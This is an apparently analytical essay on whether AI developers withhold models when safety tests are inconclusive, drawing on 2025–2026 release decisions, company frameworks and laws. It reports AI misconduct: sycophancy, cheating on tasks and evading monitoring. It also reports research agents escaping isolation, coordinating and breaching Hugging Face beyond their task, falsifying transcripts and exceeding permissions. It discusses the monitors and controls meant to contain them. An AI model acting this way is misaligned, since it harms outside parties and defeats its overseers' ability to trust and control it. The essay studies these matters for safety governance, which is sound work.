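In all three cases, the rule-out standard changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. The companies could go ahead because they had the safeguards ready. It also helped that the danger came from customers, whose requests a developer can filter and whose accounts it can close. These measures are much less useful when the doubt is about what the model might do on its own.

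### The GPT-4o update

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the new version did well in standard evaluations and in trials with a small share of users, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, so it couldn't tell whether the testers had noticed a real fault.

OpenAI released the update on 25 April because users in the trial had liked it. The updated model turned out to flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update. In its account of the episode, the company said that launching it had been "the wrong call".

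The user trial was a poor check for flattery because people often enjoy it, and a larger trial would only have measured more precisely how much they did. OpenAI could reverse the release within days because it ran the model on its own servers, but by then the update had reached a very large number of people, and some may have acted on its advice.

OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when it could not measure them precisely and the trial data looked good. Qualitative signals such as testers' unease could therefore stop a release, but OpenAI did not specify how many testers would have to object or how strongly. The company will often delay sound models if one uneasy tester is enough, but the promise changes little if it can overrule any number of them. OpenAI could learn how much objection should block a launch by recording each tester's verdict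 beforehand and checking later which verdicts had predicted problems.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, although its tests had left doubts about the model's aims, its ability to automate research and the help it could give to weapon makers. The public record of this release is the fullest for any made on inconclusive evidence.

Apollo Research tested two early versions of the model in late January. It saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model's output very often mentioned that the model was being tested, so Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment because those experiments would have taken a significant amount of time.

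The doubt about research concerned a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company could easily rule this out if a model scored below set levels on short tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels. In one automated test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one, so the ordinary results may have understated its ability.

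Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate such a job, even with the better scaffolding and prompting expected in the near future.

The biological evidence was mixed. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on a set of biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful and made slightly more errors serious enough to produce protocols that would not work. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, but called this conclusion "less clear" than it would like. One difficulty was the company's limited access to information about who might build such weapons and what help they would need.

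The model solved about 100 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic said it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress in hacking. But its policy set no formal threshold for cyber risks, so it did not have to do anything in response to these results.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the evaluation software and analyse the results. A model with bad aims could have used that work to influence the tests of its own abilities. The company considered the risk small, partly because it had found no evidence of such aims. This reasoning is partly circular, because that finding relied in part on tests the model had helped to debug.

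Anthropic decided that the model had crossed neither threshold and released it under ASL-3. It gave four main reasons for thinking the model was unlikely to sabotage anything important. Anthropic's ordinary training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous aims, its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such aims, and the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. The model was also not good enough at concealed reasoning or long-term planning to do much harm under the company's security and monitoring.

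Anthropic followed its policy for models that cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, without conceding that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. The policy required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned aims. Anthropic prepared this case as the *Sabotage Risk Report*. This approach was close to the rule-out standard, except that the report appeared on 10 February, five days after the release. It also did not resolve the doubt about biological weapons, for which Anthropic promised more research.

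METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it was much less satisfied with some of the evidence.

One of METR's two major objections was that Anthropic had little evidence to put an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was the survey of 16 employees. Three originally said the model could probably soon replace an entry-level researcher, and two said it already could. Anthropic followed up with those five, and all of them changed their answers. METR thought being singled out might have pressured them, and it did not believe such a small survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. Anthropic could have reduced the effect of any pressure by asking everyone the same follow-up questions and reporting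 the original answers as the main result.

But METR mainly disagreed about how much the alignment assessment could detect. It marked itself "uncertain" about whether the model could have hidden bad aims from the assessment. It expected the model to recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR had also seen misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had used different software and checks for the two models. Its preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring without writing out its reasoning, and METR thought that Opus 4.6 probably could too.

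After Anthropic answered METR's questions privately, some of METR's objections disappeared and others grew slightly. Anthropic told METR that its test of hidden side tasks had been flawed and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR less worried about the model's stealth but more inclined to suspect mistakes in other experiments.

Anthropic's best defence is that the chance of dangerous aims was low before any testing. In the earlier calculations, a system with a 1 per cent chance of a defect was worth releasing after a clean result, even if the test was weak. METR accepted that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce such aims, but thought the changes since Opus 4.5 might be large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour offered no strong assurance about the new model.

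The case for waiting was also stronger than usual because better evidence was obtainable. METR believed that evaluators could still build tests that would establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Apollo had described its problem as a shortage of time. METR began its official review on 11 February, after customers had started using the model, so its findings could not affect the original decision.

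There were no major incidents over the next few weeks, and METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without the evidence from those weeks. Some of the support for that conclusion therefore came from the release itself. The strength of this evidence depends on how soon a dangerous model would have caused a visible incident. If it would do so in its first month half the time, a month without incidents roughly halves the odds that the model is dangerous. If it would wait a year for a good opportunity, a month without incidents barely changes the odds.

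By August, Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in its models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Later that month, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

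Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' capabilities outpaced its work on safety and alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment as well as skill at hacking. Anthropic, by contrast, had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

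On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level, but restricted its release rather than withholding it. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities.

These restrictions do less to address the risk that the model will attack someone without being asked. Apollo's brief evaluation had shown that the evidence on this risk was still inconclusive. Later in September, AISI reported that Astra had attacked forbidden targets in simulations, which made the doubt harder to dismiss. OpenAI was very cautious about the uncertainty the restrictions address, but it released the model despite this one.

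### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The two faults are worse in combination, because a user who gets an inaccurate report of what an agent has done may not discover that it exceeded its permissions.

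Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. When an agent cannot open a file, for example, it can give up and ask for help, or look for another way in. An agent that looks for another way in finishes more tasks but is more likely to do something nobody allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so customers missed out on an improvement when OpenAI withheld it.

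The model fell short of OpenAI's standard, so the result was unfavourable rather than inconclusive. Still, the decision to withhold it deserves some credit, because the model came close and a company determined to launch could have called the result inconclusive, added a warning and released it. OpenAI's statement included no scores, so outsiders cannot judge how close it came.

The decision does show that alignment tests can stop a release when evaluators find a problem. The tests are much less likely to stop one when evaluators find little and don't know how much to trust that result, as with Opus 4.6.

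### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. The delay moved the start of training from November to January, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

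The open question this time was whether Anthropic's precautions would be good enough for a model that did not yet exist. Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That puts the burden on Anthropic to show progress before it proceeds. But Anthropic decides whether it is satisfied, and the reports mention no measurable target.

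Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes how Anthropic is using the delay. The company has moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and is now shifting well over 100 toward those areas. It has set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Much of this work protects the model from theft and would not help an evaluator decide whether the model is aligned, although the company is also reviewing its training data for that purpose.

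News reports differ on whether Anthropic has also stopped releasing models. Anthropic postponed the start of training by six weeks, but the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, suggests that it delayed a release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story published by Scripps News, states that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Business Today reports that the pause covers "some" frontier models, which Anthropic is holding until it can better detect and prevent misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* likewise reports that the company has postponed some launches because its safeguards are too weak.

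The narrower version is more plausible. Scripps News itself notes that Anthropic has continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead. A freeze on every new release would fit poorly with that position.

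Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is a smaller sacrifice relative to Anthropic's recent pace. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a year with six weeks of no progress would still bring as much improvement as about 92 weeks at the old rate. Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks of progress, since it is continuing its smaller-scale research.

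The company's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors reward caution, but it counts against the idea that shareholders will always object to a delay.

Some of Anthropic's critics thought the essay did not go far enough. Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi could find no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong, and wanted a much better safety case. The criticism is fair, because Amodei's promise requires Anthropic to stop only if it comes to believe that AI can't be built safely. If its tests became inconclusive, the company could continue without breaking the promise.

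### Has an undetermined result ever stopped a release?

The table lists the cases that bear on whether any developer has ever withheld a major release solely because the evidence was inconclusive.

| System | What was unknown | Decision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Whether people would misuse it on a large scale | Publish in stages | Nine months for the full model |
| First Claude (2022) | Its safety properties | Wait, then release | About six months |
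| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Whether it could help make biological weapons | Test further, then release | Almost a week |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Whether testers' unease reflected a real fault | Release, then withdraw | None |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Whether it could help make biological weapons | Release with stronger safeguards | None reported |
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | Whether it could help a novice cause biological harm | Release with stronger safeguards | None reported |
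| GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Whether it had reached the High cyber level | Release with stronger safeguards | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Its aims, and its abilities in research and biology | Release, then publish a risk report | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Whether it had reached the Critical cyber level, and its alignment | Pause some training, then release with restrictions | At least two weeks of training |
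| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Little, since it fell short in testing | Withhold | Planned October release cancelled |
| Anthropic's postponed models (2026) | When safeguards against misuse would be good enough | Postpone general release | Unresolved in November 2026 |

If a temporary delay counts as refusing to release a model, developers have refused because their tests were inconclusive. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its staff did not know whether the model was dangerous, and released it once they had found out. OpenAI held back GPT-2 partly for lack of evidence, but it also had a specific fear of misuse, and GPT-2 was a research model rather than a commercial product. Anthropic's delay of the first Claude is a weaker example because the company also worried about starting an AI race.

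The claim is better supported for permanent refusals. No developer in the table is known to have abandoned a finished model only because its safety tests were inconclusive. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, and Anthropic postponed its launches because it judged its safeguards inadequate.

Axios reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release. This does not establish that Anthropic withheld the model because of missing evidence, since a developer may also keep a model to itself because it is expensive to run or was only a step towards another model.

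The public record also probably misses some decisions to withhold a model. A company generally has no reason to announce such a decision, and outsiders learned of Model 2 from a risk report. Releases on weak evidence are easier to find because the model is on the market and often comes with a system card that describes the doubts.

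## Does keeping a system unreleased make it safer?

A developer that withholds a model usually keeps it, and its staff may continue to use it every day. Withholding still reduces two large risks. Criminals outside the company can't use the model, and a rare defect does less damage when fewer people use it. If a model fails once in a million uses, 100 million uses a day by customers would lead to about 100 failures a day, while 100,000 uses a day by staff would lead to about one failure every ten days.

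But a failure inside the company may do more damage than a customer's. According to the Chinese news site ITHome, OpenAI's staff can give an internal model access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's own infrastructure. If each internal failure did 1,000 times as much damage as a customer's, internal and customer failures would do equal damage in total, and withholding the model would only halve the harm.

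Withholding a system doesn't prevent theft, and thieves who took the weights could run the model without the developer's filters. Employees could also misuse the model, and those who can work with some safeguards switched off might find this easier than customers would. The model might also do things nobody authorised. If staff let it write training code for its successor, a defect in the old model could affect the new one even after the company had switched the old one off.

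OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI first classified a model as Critical in September 2026, two months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never intended to release this model. The company was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

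OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but agents that got stuck on their tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered other agents, and set up a message board to share what they had found. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

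OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

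Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would reject answers they had obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and continued anyway.

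OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in a hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, although the leaders of its security response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI started the investigation that traced the attack to the company's own agents.

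A rule against releasing the research model would not have prevented any of this. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, so in that respect the unreleased model had weaker protection than a released one. Releasing it would not necessarily have been safer, because customers could have run far more copies and some would have asked it to attack people. But OpenAI could have applied its public safeguards to more of its internal work without releasing anything.

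Other developers have this problem too. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had breached three companies during testing, an incident that Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* mentions in a headline. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The incidents may vary greatly in seriousness.

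### Doubts among staff

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported on employees' doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says that some of these sources described tests in which the models had become difficult or, at times, impossible to control. According to Daily Sabah, employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

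It is hard to judge how widespread these views are, because the most worried employees may be the most willing to speak to a journalist. Outsiders also can't examine the tests the employees described. Anthropic's response is easier to rely on because it is an official statement. Its spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

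Anthropic's point matters most if the sources are right that some models mislead the people monitoring them. Keeping such a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the staff who use it would still rely on its explanations, which may be false.

### Private advantage and outside scrutiny

After the Axios report, one critic asked why companies should keep the power and funding that come from models they consider too dangerous to release. Those models can be valuable. Daily Sabah relays Axios's claims that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. A company could also use its best model to speed up its research while customers and rivals had only older ones.

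A developer can still use a model it withholds, so it loses less than everyone else does. This makes it easier for a cautious company to wait, but it also lets a company protect a commercial advantage while claiming to act for safety. One way to tell these motives apart is to check whether the developer also restricts its own use of the model. If it says a model is too unpredictable for customers but lets thousands of employees connect it to important systems, its explanation isn't very convincing.

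Unreleased models also get less outside scrutiny. Anyone can test a released model and publish what they find, but only people chosen by the developer can test an unreleased one, and their tests may come late. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said outsiders completed their safety tests only after it had widely deployed its models internally. Another said outside tests of hacking, scheming and situational awareness took place before wide internal deployment.

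In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess its models and safeguards from the inside. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

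The Hugging Face investigation had similar limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. The records were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR has since called for independent investigations that also look for the root causes of misbehaviour in training. According to The Decoder, it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

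### Between release and refusal

A developer that isn't ready to release a model to everyone can restrict its use in several ways:

| Restriction | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved users | Misuse by strangers and the total number of failures | Misuse by approved users and unauthorised actions by the model |
| Fewer tools and permissions | The damage one failure can do | Bad advice and attempts to get around the limits |
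| A fixed period | Reliance on old evidence | Harm during the period |
| Access in stages | The number of people affected before a problem appears | Defects too rare to show in the early stages |
| The ability to recall the model | Harm after someone notices a problem | Earlier damage, stolen copies and anything the model helped to build |

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and later released a version to the public. When a model is good at hacking, this kind of delay can give selected organisations time to fix flaws before attackers get similar help. But it also gives those organisations an advantage over everyone else, so the developer should explain how it chooses them and when wider access will begin. OpenAI similarly distinguished between trusted testers and the public when it restricted Astra's hacking abilities.

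A company might also offer a model's results without offering the model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one approach being considered is to limit advanced systems to business, scientific and mathematical applications. This works particularly well for mathematics, since other people or software can check a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. The company still has to contain the model while it runs.

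*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a more formal way to choose between such options. It defines five possible decisions about a system, called "dispositions", so an organisation has options besides approving or rejecting it. Each decision needs a named decision-maker, a time limit and conditions, and applies to a specific combination of model, tools, permissions and safeguards. Under the framework, an organisation must never treat an unresolved question as evidence of safety.

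Srivastava also separates the chance of a failure from the chance that it causes harm. Let $F$ be a failure, $H$ the event that harm follows despite the safeguards, and $S$ the size of the harm. For a particular system, the expected loss per use is

$$P(F)\,P(H\mid F)\,E[S\mid H,F]$$

Suppose the bookkeeping agent drafts a wrong payment once in 1,000 attempts, a clerk misses one wrong payment in ten, and the average loss is £400. The expected loss is 4 pence per payment. If the agent paid invoices without a clerk and the average loss were £20,000, the expected loss would be £20 per payment, 500 times as much.

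The company would need evidence that the clerk catches wrong payments before relying on the lower figure. The engineers could insert wrong payments into the clerk's work and count how many get through, which is easier than finding every defect in the agent. Srivastava would give credit for a safeguard only if tests showed that it works under realistic failures. By that standard, OpenAI should not have relied on isolating its agents, because the agents had already got around the isolation in May and June. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet validated his framework in practice.

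### When a limited release is a fair experiment

Restricted access can also provide evidence that laboratory tests can't. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators mostly test AI systems in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world conditions. They also found that methods for monitoring deployed systems are still at an early stage. A developer may therefore need evidence from real-world use before it can justify releasing a system.

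OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, including mathematical research, revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, designed new tests based on the failures, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026) reports that the company restored limited internal access after replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

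Real use can also show how to interpret test results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparison between tests and similar cases in production. Models that reasoned a lot about how a test worked respected warnings more often in production than in the tests. This was surprising because developers usually worry that models will behave better in tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

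But people should not have to take part in an experiment just because its results would be useful. A limited release is fair only if it caps the harm at a tolerable level and places as much of the risk as possible on people who have agreed to it. The developer must also be able to notice trouble and withdraw the system, and must have a rule for when to stop.

The bookkeeping company could meet these conditions by offering the agent to 20 clients who agree to a trial. The company's payment software would reject any payment above £500 and allow each client only ten payments a day. The agent could then lose at most £100,000 a day, a loss the company could insure against. If staff checked every payment each evening and ended the trial after one unauthorised payment, they would limit the loss to one day's payments. At 200 payments a day, the trial would need 15 days without a wrong payment to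 support a claimed failure rate below one in 1,000. It would probably miss a defect that appears once in 10,000 payments, and it would provide less evidence about how the agent behaves with larger sums.

Monitoring is harder when the system can interfere with the records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained small parts that agents had falsified. A developer should therefore keep its logs where the model cannot change them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends this.

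OpenAI also has a clearer stopping rule than it had in June. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff should pause an activity when monitoring detects a likely violation of an important security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. ITHome reports that a central control can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds, without relying on each project to have its own off switch.

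There is some evidence that this system works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring. In the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. This test favoured the monitoring, which OpenAI had designed after studying that incident. Better evidence comes from a real escape in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a mistake in the network settings and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. But the model still reached the internet, and 15 minutes may be too long if a model can do serious damage within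 a few minutes.

A limited release also lets the developer decide later whether to release the system more widely, but only if the developer can still withdraw it when the trial ends. The bookkeeping company should therefore require its trial clients to keep another way of paying invoices until the trial is over.

### A threshold for internal use

The argument for withholding also applies to internal use that could harm outsiders. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and keeping the model unreleased did not protect the company. An evaluability threshold should therefore apply before some internal uses as well as before release.

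Developers can't be required to evaluate a model adequately before every use, because evaluators have to run the model to evaluate it. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so such a rule would have been impossible to follow. Before an evaluation, the developer instead needs evidence that the test environment will contain the model. It could have its own experts or an earlier model try to break out, and fix any weaknesses they find before testing a more capable model there.

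OpenAI's November account follows a similar division. OpenAI requires a review before each new stage and uses different protections at each one. During research, it relies mainly on keeping models in isolated environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and for external deployment, it also protects against misuse at scale. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's published training guidelines don't cover either kind of deployment. The guidelines do propose tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. A similar rule before internal deployment would be close to an evaluability threshold.

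Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors. If staff used the model 100,000 times a day for other work in that time and found no serious misbehaviour, the upper bound on the rate of such misbehaviour would be about one in 470,000 uses. This assumes that staff would notice every case, and that building a successor would not give the model new reasons or opportunities to misbehave. A model that could hide its aims for two weeks would pass. The wait is therefore most useful if evaluators use it to search for problems, and if the developer extends it when the evidence remains unclear.

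Strict rules for internal use would also slow research that could make models safer. OpenAI says its tighter security has caused significant costs and delays, which it has tried to limit by giving priority to safety and alignment work when it moves projects to secure environments. A developer can also vary the evidence it requires according to what the model is allowed to do. It might require little evidence before letting a model summarise documents on an isolated computer, more before connecting it to the internet, and the most before letting it change the training of its successor. The bookkeeping company could try its agent on its own accounts before offering it to clients, because the company would bear most of the losses. But it should still cap the payments the agent can make, since a wrong instruction could also affect someone else's account.

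## Do policies and laws impose such a rule, and can it survive competition?

When the evidence on a new model is inconclusive, most company policies and laws leave the developer to decide what to do. Some require stronger safeguards, and others require the developer to publish its reasoning. A European code of practice is the main text that comes close to requiring a developer to withhold such a model, but it applies only to companies that have signed it.

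### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models advanced faster than it could adopt the necessary safety procedures. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the policy set out most of the steps to follow after an inconclusive test of a dangerous ability. Under the rule-out standard, Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards. If those weren't ready, it had to find interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and if it couldn't find any, it had to withdraw the model.

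A footnote in the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to act.

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it believes its models are, and on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe its planned safety work. After an inconclusive test, the company still has to explain itself, but it has more freedom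 to decide what to do.

Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may almost never have a lead it considers significant. Anthropic did delay its next model in November, but voluntarily. Amodei says the company hopes to formalise such steps over time.

Companies may revise their frameworks often in good faith. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared such commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it notices problems. He suggested that critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve the important open questions. Anthropic admitted that its biology tests could no longer answer the question they were meant to answer. But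 version 3.0 of its framework reduced the consequences of an inconclusive test without providing a better test, so the question remains open.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is strictest for models that reach the Critical level, which require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on Astra before it knew whether the model was Critical, which is close to what the rule-out standard requires.

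The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That last condition makes it harder for two developers to use each other as an excuse to remove safeguards step by step. Rigorous confirmation may be difficult because OpenAI would have to establish what another developer's model can do, and it sometimes cannot establish this for its own models.

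A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. It may deploy a model if the risk falls within those levels, with a safety margin. Neither rule covers a model whose remaining risk OpenAI cannot estimate well enough to know which rule applies. The document mentions the rule-out standard, but only as something OpenAI has applied in the past "out of an abundance of caution".

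The framework's highest risk tier for loss of control resembles an evaluability threshold. A model qualifies partly by being stealthy enough that monitoring it "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". But it must also outperform the most expert humans on most complex projects, so a less capable model that nobody could monitor would not qualify. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

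When OpenAI (2026) announced this second framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the text dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so it is unclear whether it will keep the exception for competition.

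The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability. Once a model reaches such a level, DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing it and, for some abilities that could speed up AI research, before large-scale internal deployment. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but DeepMind both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. The February 2025 version added that the company's adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore, at some point, reserved the right to do less if their rivals do.

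### Duties to disclose and duties to withhold

If a law requires only disclosure, a developer can release a model on weak evidence as long as it describes that evidence. A duty to withhold would stop the release. The main rules in Europe and the United States combine the two in different ways:

| Rule | What the developer or user must disclose | When it must withhold or stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Its risk assessment, to the EU's AI Office | Unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable |
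| California's frontier AI law | Its safety framework, reports on new models, and serious incidents | Only if its own framework requires it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | Only if its own framework requires it |
| US rule for federal agencies | Its high-impact uses of AI and any waivers | If it has not done the required testing |

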